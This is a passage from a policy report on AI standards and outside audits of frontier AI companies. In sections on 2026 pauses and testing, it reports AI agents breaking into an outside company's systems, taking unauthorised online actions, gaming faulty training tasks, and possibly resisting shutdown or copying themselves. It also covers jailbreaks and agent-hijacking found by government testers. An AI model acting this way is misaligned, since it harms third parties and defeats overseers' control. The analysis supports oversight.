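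Even with a law in place, officials might be unable to stop some models. The report recommends that developers prepare shutdown procedures with their cloud providers and have independent experts test those procedures regularly, partly to ensure a model cannot resist or copy itself elsewhere. But the report acknowledges that a model already running on outside servers would be hard to disable, according to Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*. Once a developer has published a model's files for anyone to download, other people's copies can keep running even if the developer fully obeys a shutdown order.

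## Who can raise the standard, and how fast

Even an honest inspector backed by a powerful regulator can't demand more of a company than the standard requires. A standard is fixed if the body that checks compliance cannot change it, or can change it only slowly or with the consent of those it checks. In some industries a fixed standard does little harm for years, since a fire exit that was wide enough in 2013 is still wide enough now, but AI models change much faster.

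### How quickly a standard ages

METR measures AI models by the length of task they can complete. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), that length was 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which came out nine months later. A correction in March lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20 per cent.

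Several estimates from 2026 suggest that the length doubles about every four months. The UK's AI Security Institute put it at 4.2 months in May, using a stricter measure on which the model has to succeed 80 per cent of the time. Anthropic wrote "roughly every four months" in June. The growth between two revisions of a standard is then

growth = 2^(months between revisions ÷ months per doubling)

If a body revises its standard once a year, models will be able to do tasks eight times as long by the next revision. If its tests were designed for a model that could work alone for two hours, that model's successor could work alone for 16 hours a year later, and a two-hour test would reveal little about what it might do after the first two hours.

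The table shows the growth at three rates. METR estimates seven months for 2019 to 2025 and 89 days for the period since 2024.

| Time since last revision | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 89 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3 times | 8 times | 17 times |
| 18 months | 6 times | 23 times | 71 times |
| 3 years | 35 times | 512 times | about 5,100 times |
| 5 years | 380 times | about 33,000 times | about 1.5 million times |

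The five-year figures illustrate how doubling compounds and are not forecasts. If the length of tasks a model can handle grew 33,000-fold from 16 hours today, it would reach about 260 years of full-time work for one person. Nobody knows whether the trend will last that long, and METR already considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable. A model that can do tasks eight times as long is also not necessarily eight times as dangerous. The one-year figures are more useful, because even at the slowest rate, task length more than triples in a year.

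Traditional standards bodies take more than a year to develop a standard. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) takes 18, 24 or 36 months. *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, by Roberts and Ziosi, draws on 50 experts' descriptions of how AI standards are made. ISO has faster procedures, but Roberts and Ziosi warn that these involve less scrutiny and make it easier for companies to capture the process. They conclude that traditional bodies should standardise well-established practices and leave the newest tests to industry groups and government institutes, which work faster.

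A rule that test computers stay disconnected from the internet will probably still make sense in five years, as will a deadline for reporting incidents, but tests and pass marks go out of date much faster. *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2024) points out that a published test can end up in a model's training data, in which case a high score may only reflect training on the test questions. A limit on a risk score can also become a target, because a company that finds safety expensive will get as close to the limit as it can.

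A model can also become more dangerous after it has passed its tests, even if the model doesn't change. Manheim and colleagues give the example of AutoGPT, a program from early 2023 that used several copies of a language model to carry out multi-step plans. People had assumed a model that only produced text could not do this, so nobody had tested for it.

When standards arrive late, companies often decide for themselves what the law requires. The EU's AI Act leaves much of the technical detail for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or policing, to two private standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC. They missed their August 2025 deadline, according to Just Security's *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting*. The EU has since postponed the duties for these systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Until the standards exist, each company has to decide how many errors are acceptable,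 and a court with no other standard to apply may later judge the company by its own documents.

Just Security reports that federal guidelines from 1978, written for paper-and-pencil tests, still define how American employers check a hiring test for discrimination. Under the best-known rule, a test is suspect if one group's pass rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate. If 50 of 100 men pass, at least 40 of 100 women should. An employer can apply this rule to an AI tool, but the guidelines have no specifications for software that learns from past hiring decisions.

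### Who has a vote

The Forest Stewardship Council (FSC), founded in 1993, shows how a mixed body can share control of a standard. It writes rules for managing forests, and separate audit firms certify forests and timber companies against them. Its members vote in three chambers. The economic chamber includes timber companies and retailers, the social chamber includes unions and Indigenous groups, and the environmental chamber includes conservation groups. Each chamber has a third of the votes, however many members it has. Within each chamber, half the votes go to members from richer countries and half to members from poorer ones. A motion needs a majority in every chamber, so companies can't outvote the others by recruiting more companies.

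This protects minorities, but it is slow. The FSC used to refuse to certify plantations on land cleared of natural forest after November 1994. In 2017 members asked for a new policy on cleared land. In 2022 they voted to move the cut-off date to the end of 2020 and to require companies that had cleared forest between the two dates to repair some of the damage. The rules took effect in July 2023, nearly six years after the request. People can reasonably disagree about whether the change made the standard stricter.

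The European committee that writes the AI standards has no such chambers. CEN and CENELEC do not publish its membership, so Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, searched mainly LinkedIn for people who said they took part or whom colleagues had named. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* identifies 143 people:

| Background | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
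| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

The count is incomplete, since the European Commission said more than 200 experts were involved. It could also be skewed if company employees are more likely than campaigners to list their committee work on LinkedIn. But the British committee that feeds into the European one publishes a list of its members, and only two of the 89 come from civil society.

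These experts draft the standards, but national standards organisations vote on them. The EU pays for four organisations to represent consumers, workers, environmental interests and small businesses, but none of them has a vote. A multinational company can join the national organisation in every country where it has an office. One expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that people from seven countries had voiced similar opinions in a meeting and turned out to have the same line manager. The expert was anonymous, but some of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees described the same tactic at ISO, where each country has one vote.

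The Commission acknowledged that industry had the majority and called this a "functional feature" of highly technical standards. It also said that civil society was better represented than in other areas of product safety.

*Taking Standards Seriously* (Mueller and Yoo, 2025) makes the fullest case for industry's expertise. Governments struggle to hire AI specialists when companies pay some new PhDs as much as $800,000 a year. Developers are also the first to see new abilities and new kinds of failure in AI systems. European officials spent more than a year drafting a law for systems with a single purpose, and had to rewrite it when ChatGPT became popular. Mueller and Yoo add that companies dominate government rule-making too, so handing the job to a regulator would not remove their influence. Companies' interests can also conflict, since a chip maker and a developer of AI apps may want different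 rules.

These are good reasons to include engineers on the committee, but weaker reasons to give their employers most of the votes. An engineer can explain what a test would cost and whether it works without deciding whether companies must run it. A committee with an industry majority can also still know little about the most capable models. Roberts and Ziosi heard that OpenAI and several other advanced AI companies were largely absent from ISO's work.

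Adding more civil society groups is also difficult. One of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees compared people whom large technology companies pay to spend 80 hours a week on standards with campaigners who struggle to find five. Another estimated that a newcomer needs over 18 months to become comfortable with the process. Some said efforts to include more people had slowed the work, because new members reopened questions that the others had nearly settled.

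Mueller and Yoo suggest requiring consensus within each group on a standards committee, an arrangement close to the FSC's chambers. Standards bodies usually work by consensus, which doesn't require unanimity. If civil society groups made up 15 per cent of a committee and most of them objected, the rest could still declare a consensus after seriously considering the objections. Under the suggested rule, the 13 civil society representatives on the European committee could block a weak standard that 130 others supported.

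But the same rule would let companies veto a stronger standard, and in AI an old standard becomes weaker in practice as models improve. Chambers would therefore work better if standards expired. If a testing requirement lapsed after a year and no company could claim to meet the standard until members renewed it, companies that wanted the certificate could not gain by delaying.

None of the AI plans has chambers. Hassabis's proposal would give independent experts a majority on the board, so they could presumably tighten the tests over the companies' objections. But SAFA's founders would set their own requirements, at least at first.

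### Why campaigners leave

Civil society groups do not always gain much influence from having seats. MSI Integrity's *Not Fit-for-Purpose* (2020) reviews 40 international bodies, including the FSC, in which companies and civil society groups set standards affecting human rights. Of those that disclosed who made their decisions, 98 per cent included both industry and civil society, but only 13 per cent included the people the standards were supposed to protect, such as farm workers or villagers living near a mine. *The New Regulators* (2018), a study of such bodies by the Kenan Institute for Ethics, found that 40 per cent had a governing body on which one group was over-represented.

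MSI Integrity concluded that the experiment had failed. It thought these bodies were useful for learning and building trust, but could not hold companies to account or replace regulation. *A Decade of Research Finds Systemic Failures* (2020), MSI Integrity's press summary, reports that almost a third of the bodies had no way for workers or communities to complain. Only five of the 20 oldest had directly measured their effects on workers and communities in the previous five years.

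With so few measurements, it is hard to tell whether the bodies worked. One of the 40 is the Roundtable on Sustainable Palm Oil, whose certificates probably slowed deforestation. MSI Integrity judged the bodies by whether they protected human rights, and a body could fail that test and still improve some practices.

Two replies to the review were fairly mild. *Response to MSI Integrity report*, from ISEAL, an alliance of sustainability standards, welcomed the research and agreed that standards bodies are only one of the many kinds of organisation needed to protect human rights. *Time to Bury MSIs?* answered its own question with "not so fast". It came from Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, where MSI Integrity's research had begun ten years earlier.

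Some campaigners have given up on changing a standards body from within and left it. Global Witness, which had exposed how diamonds paid for wars in Africa, helped create the Kimberley Process, a certification scheme for rough diamonds that began in 2003. Governments make its decisions by consensus, and industry and civil society take part as non-voting observers. The scheme defines conflict diamonds as those that rebels sell to fund wars against legitimate governments, which leaves out violence by governments. In 2008 Zimbabwe's army killed about 200 people while seizing the Marange diamond fields. When the Kimberley Process later allowed exports from Marange, Global Witness concluded that the scheme could not be fixed from within, and left in December 2011.

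The Kimberley Process answers such criticism by saying that conflict diamonds, its original target, have fallen from as much as 15 per cent of the trade in the 1990s to less than 1 per cent. Some of that fall came from the end of wars in Angola and Sierra Leone, and the figure uses the narrow definition that Global Witness objected to. Other civil society groups stayed and kept pressing for a wider definition. Governments were still negotiating over it in 2025 because the consensus rule let a few of them block a change that most supported.

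The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, left the Global Network Initiative (GNI) for a different reason. It had helped to found the GNI, in which Google, Microsoft, Yahoo and others promised to protect users' privacy and free expression from government demands and to let outside assessors check that they did. In 2013 Edward Snowden's leaks revealed the scale of American surveillance. The Foundation resigned that October because the law prevented companies from telling other members what the government had made them do, and it did not want to lend its name to statements about privacy without knowing what the companies were withholding.

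In January 2014 the Global Network Initiative (GNI) reported that Google, Microsoft and Yahoo were complying with its principles, but admitted that American secrecy laws had kept its assessors from examining national security requests. It used this limit to argue for changing the law. That was reasonable, but the three companies had still passed an assessment that left out the practice people were most worried about. A similar gap could appear in AI if companies did secret work for a military or intelligence agency and a safety council could not inspect it.

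A group that leaves a standards body can embarrass it, but the group also loses its access and whatever influence it had. The threat to leave is strongest when the body needs the group's reputation. An AI safety council could strengthen that threat by publishing dissenting members' objections, so that they could be heard without resigning.

### Standards that rose and fell

The Financial Action Task Force, which uses lists to put pressure on countries with weak controls on money laundering, made its checks harder to pass. Its earlier reviews concentrated on whether a country had the right laws and institutions. In 2013 it added a separate test of whether they worked. Reviewers now rate a country as high, substantial, moderate or low on each of 11 outcomes, such as whether the authorities confiscate criminals' money.

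The change addressed both kinds of decoupling. A country could no longer do well overall just by passing a law that nobody enforced, or by setting up an enforcement unit that achieved nothing. Without the change, the Task Force could not have found in 2022 that laws had improved much more than practice.

The governments that approved the test would also have to take it, so governments can agree to a harder inspection of themselves. It helped that the test would apply to all of them. But they approved it 23 years after the Task Force issued its first recommendations in 1990.

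Anthropic, by contrast, loosened its own safety policy. It had pledged to pause if its models became too dangerous for its existing safeguards, but the version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped that pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

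Anthropic argued that if one careful company stopped while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world could become less safe. It also said that a single company would need government help to achieve some of the strongest safeguards, and that tests often could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. In place of the pledge, it promised to publish plans for improving safety and regular reports on its models' risks.

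The argument about competitors is serious, and it matches the earlier calculation in which a safety programme cost much less once rivals had to run it too. But it also means that Anthropic weakened its promise to pause under the competition that makes a pause hardest and perhaps most necessary. An auditor who checked the company only against its own policy would have had to apply the weaker version from the day it took effect. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish such changes and the reasons for them within 30 days, so the public can at least learn about them.

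An outside body could have kept the old requirement in force, although Anthropic could have left if membership was voluntary. The Task Force's governments raised their standard together, while Anthropic was trying to keep a difficult promise alone. This suggests that a shared standard is easier to raise and maintain than separate company policies.

### A permanent standards board

Manheim and colleagues think that one-off AI standards can do harm, because they multiply, contradict one another and go out of date with nobody responsible for withdrawing them. They propose a permanent AI audit standards board that would keep revising the methods auditors use. Auditors, companies, regulators, ethicists and the public would contribute, and specialist groups would write guidance for fields such as medicine and policing.

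The board would rely on broad principles and add detailed rules as needed. For example, a principle might require a company to disclose how it tested a model, and the board could issue new guidance whenever a better test appeared. Broad principles leave more to an auditor's judgment, which helps when the technology changes, but they also give a company more room to argue that it has complied. Manheim and colleagues therefore also want rules that set minimum requirements.

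The proposed board would be independent of the companies and separate from the lawmakers who decide what AI may do. An audit might establish that a company had trained its model on copyrighted books, but lawmakers would decide whether to allow such training. Auditors would report the problems they found even if the company fixed them before release. Otherwise a company could submit an unsafe model, fix only the faults the auditor noticed, and receive a clean report.

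One of their models is the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), which writes the accounting rules for American companies. It has permanent staff and answers new questions as they arise. Since 2002, public companies have had to pay a fee that supports it, so none can threaten to withdraw funding.

Even a permanent board like FASB can be slow and can give in to pressure. During the financial crisis, critics complained that its rules let banks wait too long before recording losses on bad loans. FASB issued a stricter rule in 2016, about eight years after the crisis began. But in March 2009, when members of Congress demanded looser rules for valuing the assets that were hurting banks' accounts, it approved changes within about three weeks.

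An AI board could face the same imbalance, because companies notice the cost of a strict rule immediately, while the public may not notice a weak one until something goes wrong. Manheim and colleagues accept that a board alone would not prevent capture, but they think open meetings and documents would make capture easier to see.

### Competing private regulators

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark proposed using competition to keep standards up to date. A government would set the results it wanted, such as an acceptable level of risk, and license several private regulators to achieve them. Each AI company would have to hire one of these regulators and follow its rules. The regulators would compete to find cheaper or better methods, and the government would check their results and withdraw the licences of those that failed.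 The private regulators would have a commercial reason to write new tests for each model, so officials would not need to.

Fathom, a non-profit that says it accepts no money from AI companies, has promoted a voluntary version. A state attorney general would license independent organisations that include a wide range of interests. A company certified by one of them could use its certificate as a defence if sued over injury or property damage, unless it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The organisation could revoke the certificate, and the attorney general could revoke the organisation's licence. California's SB 813 adopted state-approved assessors but not such a strong defence, so companies have less reason to use the assessors.

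One objection to private regulators is that companies will choose the most lenient one. Factories under Gujarat's old audit system similarly chose auditors who reported few violations. A private regulator that invented a demanding new test could lose customers to one that didn't, and competition would then lower standards.

Mueller and Yoo answer a similar objection about competing standards bodies. They expect a company that moved to a lenient body to face a public backlash and perhaps stricter laws. These threats would work best if people could easily compare the standards, but few will read two technical documents to find out which requires better tests. Egan and colleagues' study of financial advisers showed that some customers ignore even simple public records of misconduct.

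Hadfield and Clark rely more on the government to measure results and punish lax regulators. This could work for common harms, such as fraud or mistakes in hiring, because officials would soon have many cases to compare. It would work badly for rare disasters. Suppose two private regulators each oversee three companies. Each company under the strict regulator has a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster in any year, and each company under the lax one has a 2 per cent chance. The chance that neither group has a disaster in five years is

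0.99¹⁵ × 0.98¹⁵ ≈ 0.64

So there is a 64 per cent chance that both regulators would have a perfect record, even though one allows twice the risk of the other. The government could not rely on results alone and would have to examine the regulators' methods, which requires much of the expertise it hoped to leave to the market.

The state could instead assign regulators to companies, as California is considering for its evaluators, but the regulators would then no longer compete for customers. Or companies could choose their own regulators, with the government setting a minimum that every private regulator must enforce. Regulators could then compete over how to meet the minimum, but someone would still have to raise it whenever models outgrew it.

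## What outside checks have changed at AI companies so far

No AI safety council has inspected a frontier company, but researchers, officials, government testers and campaigners have all checked AI companies in some way. Outsiders can often see what a company changed afterwards, but it is harder to tell whether the check caused the change, because a company under scrutiny usually has other reasons to change.

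### Two older cases

The best-documented effect dates from 2018, when Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published an audit called Gender Shades. They ran three companies' face-analysis software on photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from Africa and Europe and counted how often it got the person's sex wrong. The software made few mistakes about light-skinned men and many about darker-skinned women. Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test later in 2018 and added two companies that the first audit had not named (*Actionable Auditing*, 2019). The table shows the error rates for darker-skinned women.

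| Company | First audit | Second audit |
|---|---|---|
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |

All three companies named in the first audit released new versions within seven months, and Raji and Buolamwini found that accuracy improved most for darker-skinned women, the group the audit had highlighted. So the audit probably caused at least part of the improvement. The comparison with Amazon and Kairos is weaker evidence than it looks, because the first audit did not include them and their software may have been improving too, from a worse start. The named companies also knew what kind of photographs the auditors used, so they could have adjusted their software specifically for that test.

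The auditors could test the software without the companies' permission because it was on sale. The fault was easy to describe, and a company that fixed it had a better product to sell. An outsider who wants to know how a frontier company trains its models has none of these advantages.

New York City's law on hiring software carries penalties but seems to have achieved less. Local Law 144, passed in 2021 and in effect since 2023, forbids employers to use an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The auditor compares how often the tool favours applicants of each sex and race. The employer has to publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool, but can keep using it even if the results are bad.

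The city's rules also do not specify how the auditor gets access to the tool, what evidence to collect or how to interpret it, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out. Employers may leave some historical data out of the audit as long as they disclose the omission.

In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students check 391 employers for the required documents. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The law covers only tools that play a large part in a decision, and each employer judges whether its own tool does, so an outsider can't tell whether an employer with no published audit lacks such a tool or is ignoring the law. Almost none of the published audits showed a tool failing the four-fifths rule on discrimination. The tools may have been fair, or employers with bad results may have decided the law did not apply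 to them.

In December 2025 the state's comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of the city's enforcement. His staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, where the city's consumer agency had found one, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). If all 17 were real, the city had caught about 6 per cent of them. According to the comptroller's statement, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) republished, the agency had particular trouble when an employer disclosed nothing. The law relied on employers to disclose that they were using a tool, even though those with the most to hide had the strongest reason to keep quiet.

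DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the state comptroller called the city's enforcement of the law, Local Law 144, "ineffective". Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* says the city agreed to adopt most of his recommendations. The audit has at least led the city to promise changes, but nobody has shown that the law made hiring fairer.

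### Promises to the White House and in Seoul

In July 2023, seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. These included having people try to break their models before release, protecting the files that contain a trained model, and helping users recognise AI-generated content. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple joined in 2024.

The July text covered only models more powerful than the industry's best at the time, so a company could keep several of the promises just by never surpassing that level. The September text compared each new model with the company's own best one, which made the promises relevant to smaller developers.

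The White House commitments did not assign anyone to check whether companies kept them. Two years later, Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored each company's public conduct against a list of criteria in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). *Lab Behavior & Industry*, an online summary of research on AI companies, gives the scores. The average was 53 per cent. Companies did best on sharing safety research (71 per cent) and reasonably well on trying to break their own models (62 per cent). They scored 34 per cent for letting outsiders report faults and 17 per cent for protecting model files, where 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

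These scores measure what a company discloses publicly. A developer with excellent security would score zero if it published nothing about it, so the 17 per cent reflects secrecy as well as neglect. The scores also cannot show whether the promises changed anything, because nobody had scored the same companies before they signed. The July signatories averaged 69 per cent and the September ones 45 per cent, but this gap looks like a selection effect, because the July group included OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which already had large safety teams.

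At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, later joined by four others, promised to publish safety frameworks before the Paris summit of February 2025. Each company was to define the level of risk it would consider intolerable and explain how it would stay below that level. METR counted 12 companies with published frameworks in 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published theirs before the Seoul meeting, so at most nine of the 12 can have resulted from the promise.

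Several of those nine appeared in the days before the Paris summit, which suggests that the deadline mattered, though not every company met it. Eight of the 20 companies were missing from METR's count. xAI released only a draft in February, said the final version would follow within three months, and took about six.

Besides frameworks, companies promised in Seoul not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below their own limits. No outsider had the access to check whether they kept this promise, and each company could still rewrite its limits, as Anthropic did when it dropped its pledge to pause.

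### Faults that government testers found

Government institutes have found specific faults that companies then fixed. In September 2025, OpenAI reported that the US institute, CAISI, had found two security holes in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. An attacker who combined them with a trick for hijacking AI agents could control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the holes within one business day.

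The UK's institute tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse and sent the company more than a dozen reports of weaknesses. OpenAI said some of these reports led to engineering changes or to new training for the filters that block dangerous requests. In the same month, Anthropic wrote that the two institutes had found ways around its own safeguards, including one method that worked on many kinds of harmful request. Anthropic said it responded by restructuring the safeguards rather than just blocking that method.

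The checks plausibly caused these repairs, since the companies fixed the faults that testers reported to them. But the accounts come from the companies, which choose the cases they describe, and outsiders cannot count the faults that an institute reported and a company left unfixed. Companies would also want to repair faults like these once they knew about them, since customers would leave a product that let strangers into their accounts. The examples fit the optimists' view that companies often run risks out of ignorance, but they are little evidence of what a company would do if a repair meant giving up a launch.

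Outside testing before a launch has since become more common. OpenAI says it has supported independent tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4, and that the tests for GPT-5 covered deception, long autonomous tasks, laboratory planning and cyber attack. A company can publish such results with a model without having changed the model or its launch date. The public learns more from the results, but outsiders usually can't tell whether they affect the company's decisions.

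### Letter grades

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against dangerous AI, gives AI companies letter grades. A panel of outside experts reviews each company on more than 30 indicators in six areas, using public documents and the companies' answers to a questionnaire. In the answers that the Future of Life Institute (2025) published, for example, OpenAI said that outside testers of its o3 model had worked with early versions as well as the final candidates.

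In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. The other five companies, xAI, Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba, received a D or lower. Five months earlier, DeepSeek and Z.ai had received an F. They may have improved since then, but the institute also changed its panel and indicators, and a different panel might grade the same conduct differently.

The published grades seem to have had, at most, some effect on what companies disclose. xAI published its final safety framework in August 2025, a month after receiving a D. The grade could have prompted this, but so could xAI's overdue Seoul promise, or the journalists and campaigners who had been pointing out the delay for months.

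Google DeepMind objected that the index did not cover all its safety work, which is unavoidable for an index based on public documents and questionnaires. Others might distrust the grader, since the institute organised the 2023 open letter asking companies to pause developing powerful AI, and a company that disagrees with that goal may expect to do badly. A more practical weakness is that a company can improve its grade by publishing a policy, which is much easier than changing how its engineers work. A business choosing an AI model also has little reason to care whether a company got a C or a C+, unlike a diner looking at a restaurant's grade.

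### What led to the pauses of 2026

Before 2026, it was hard to find a case where a frontier company had visibly given up time or money for safety. Several occurred that year, most of them after AI agents had accessed external computer systems during tests and training. The table lists the main cases and what happened immediately before each.

| Date | Step | What came before it |
|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic froze changes to its training tasks for about a month | Its own monitoring had found faults in them |
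| July–August | Anthropic paused cyber tests and some training | A search of its own records, which OpenAI's disclosure had prompted |
| July–August | OpenAI paused some training and delayed its largest run | The Hugging Face break-in, and an internal finding about a new model |
| August | OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research investigate | Public exposure of the break-in |
| September | Anthropic and OpenAI promised embedded evaluators | The incidents, and growing calls for a slowdown |
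| September | OpenAI shelved its next Astra model | Its own tests |

None of the pauses followed a finding by an outside auditor. Some followed internal monitoring, and the largest followed an accident that had become public.

Anthropic's April freeze is the best evidence that a company will sometimes act on its own. Models learn partly by attempting many practice tasks and being rewarded for success, so a model can learn to cheat on a faulty task instead of solving it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company noticed in February that a model in training was writing notes to an imaginary reviewer, and threw away three days of training to undo the habit. By spring, staff were creating practice tasks faster than the company could vet them. During the April freeze, the company found problems with more than 10 per cent of the tasks in use, and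 put those tasks back only after repairing them.

Anthropic published this account on 31 August, after its own incidents, when it had an interest in showing that it had been careful. But the account includes an unflattering detail, which is that human reviewers approved some faulty tasks after dismissing warnings from automated monitors as false alarms. An internal check, like an external one, can fail when the person who receives the warning would rather not act on it.

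The summer pauses began after Hugging Face reported the break-in on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably been responsible. OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to go through its records, where it found three incidents of its own. Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of unreleased models, briefly paused its internal ones, and stopped higher-risk training for several weeks. *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Axios, 2026) also reported the pauses. In a later analysis, Anthropic acknowledged that its checks before release had given no warning of misbehaviour that serious.

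Anthropic already had the records, and it looked at them because a competitor had found something. So publicity about one company changed the practice of another, as it did in 1994, when stockbrokers narrowed the gap between their buying and selling prices.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for the company's pause: the break-in, and preliminary evidence that an unreleased model, Astra, might have reached the most dangerous level for cyber attack in OpenAI's own safety policy. For two weeks, OpenAI stopped one kind of training on models meant for release. It also held back its largest planned run, which restarted on 28 August. Because the two reasons arrived together, nobody can say whether OpenAI would have paused over the internal finding alone.

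The changes at OpenAI went beyond paperwork. Before the break-in, the company had not monitored every test and training run in which a model could use tools. Afterwards it required monitoring for all such runs with its more capable models, and told staff to stop a run if they could not dismiss a serious alert within 30 minutes. It estimates that the monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the monitored models. A company would be unlikely to commit that much computing power just to get a better grade. The figures are OpenAI's own, though, and no outsider has confirmed that staff follow the 30-minute rule.

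In September OpenAI decided not to release its next Astra model because the model did not stay within the limits of its tasks, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. This is the clearest case of a company giving up a launch after an internal test. But OpenAI made the decision two months after its agents broke into another company, while officials and journalists were watching closely. A year earlier, the same test result might have led only to a warning in the documentation.

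### When the testers are part of the problem

Outside testing also contributed to some of the incidents. The three that Anthropic disclosed in July happened in a test environment run by another organisation, which had left it connected to the internet by mistake. On 4 August the UK's AI Security Institute reported that an Anthropic model had taken unauthorised actions online during the institute's own tests, for which the institute had deliberately given the model internet access.

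Anthropic says it uses outside partners because they offer an independent opinion and more varied tests than it could build alone. But cybersecurity testers often work with models whose safeguards the company has reduced, so a careless tester can do more damage than an ordinary customer.

Anthropic responded by asking every organisation that tests unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices. Testers should cut the test environment off from the internet by default. Before the test begins, they should have the model itself try to escape the environment, under close human supervision. They should also confirm beforehand that the task can be solved, because agents given an impossible task tend to look for a way around it. They should monitor each run and stop it if the model goes outside its limits.

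These rules are sensible, and Anthropic says it follows them too. But they let the company being tested set the standard for its testers. An independent body could write the same rules without giving a company a reason to exclude a tester it found inconvenient.

### What the outside investigations changed

The public learned a good deal about how the agents had behaved from METR and Redwood Research's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, but the investigation's effect on OpenAI is less clear. OpenAI announced its new safeguards on 18 August, eight days before the investigators published. The investigators had been on site before the announcement, so what they learned could have influenced the company, and METR says their work informed part of OpenAI's own report. But the agreement excluded OpenAI's planned repairs from the investigation, so the investigators could explain what the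 agents had done without assessing whether the company had fixed the cause.

According to The Decoder, METR also wants independent researchers to trace this kind of misbehaviour to its root cause, such as particular training runs, and to judge whether the developer's planned fixes would deal with it. Six days was enough to describe the accident, which is easier than explaining it and assessing the fixes. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

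An earlier outside review, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, did not prevent the accident. OpenAI and other companies had described for the report how they monitored their own use of AI. The break-in happened about four months later, in the kind of run that OpenAI's monitoring did not fully cover. One accident does not show that the review was useless, since nobody knows what else might have happened without it. But it does suggest that describing a company's risks gives weak protection when the company has no duty to respond.

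The most direct disagreement between a company and its outside reviewers came in November. Anthropic had asked METR to examine the part of its August risk report about AI systems that speed up AI development. Faster development matters for safety because it leaves less time to find out what each new model can do, and Anthropic's policy sets an early warning threshold for it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from its models in mid-July was low, but said the models might plausibly have crossed the threshold already.

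Outside checks exist to produce findings like this one, in which a well-informed outsider thought a company might have misjudged its position under its own rule. It is less clear what should follow, because METR cannot declare that Anthropic has crossed the threshold and no regulator applies the policy. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said the same day that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He promised that within weeks the company would publish its own analysis, say where it stood under its policy, and take new safety measures. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports his statement and METR's estimate that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier.

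Outsiders will find it hard to judge who is right. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, though METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk. McCandlish accepted that this made the work harder to check. He argued that publishing the details would show other companies how to speed up, which would increase the danger METR was worried about. The argument is reasonable, but it would also justify withholding almost anything important about how a frontier company works. Letting a regulator read the full report in confidence would avoid the problem.

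### Whether the embedded evaluators have arrived

On 12 September Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would admit embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside the company with nearly the same access as an employee. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the main argument for them, which is that testing shortly before release could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo hopes to do embedded evaluations itself, but its point about timing is correct.

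By early December the promise was partly fulfilled, and more fully at Anthropic than at OpenAI.

| Company | Evaluator | Task | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Risk assessment | At work since October |
| Anthropic | SecureBio | Review of the chemical and biological part of a risk report | Narrower access, needs approval to publish |
| Anthropic | Faculty, owned by Accenture | Tests of models and safeguards | Early stage |
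| OpenAI | Transluce | Review of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six-week pilot due to start in early December |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers | Four-month pilot agreed, start date not announced |
| OpenAI | METR | Review of the largest training run, then of monitoring | Agreement signed, second part only preliminary |
| OpenAI | Goodfire | Analysis of what happens inside models during training | Agreement signed |

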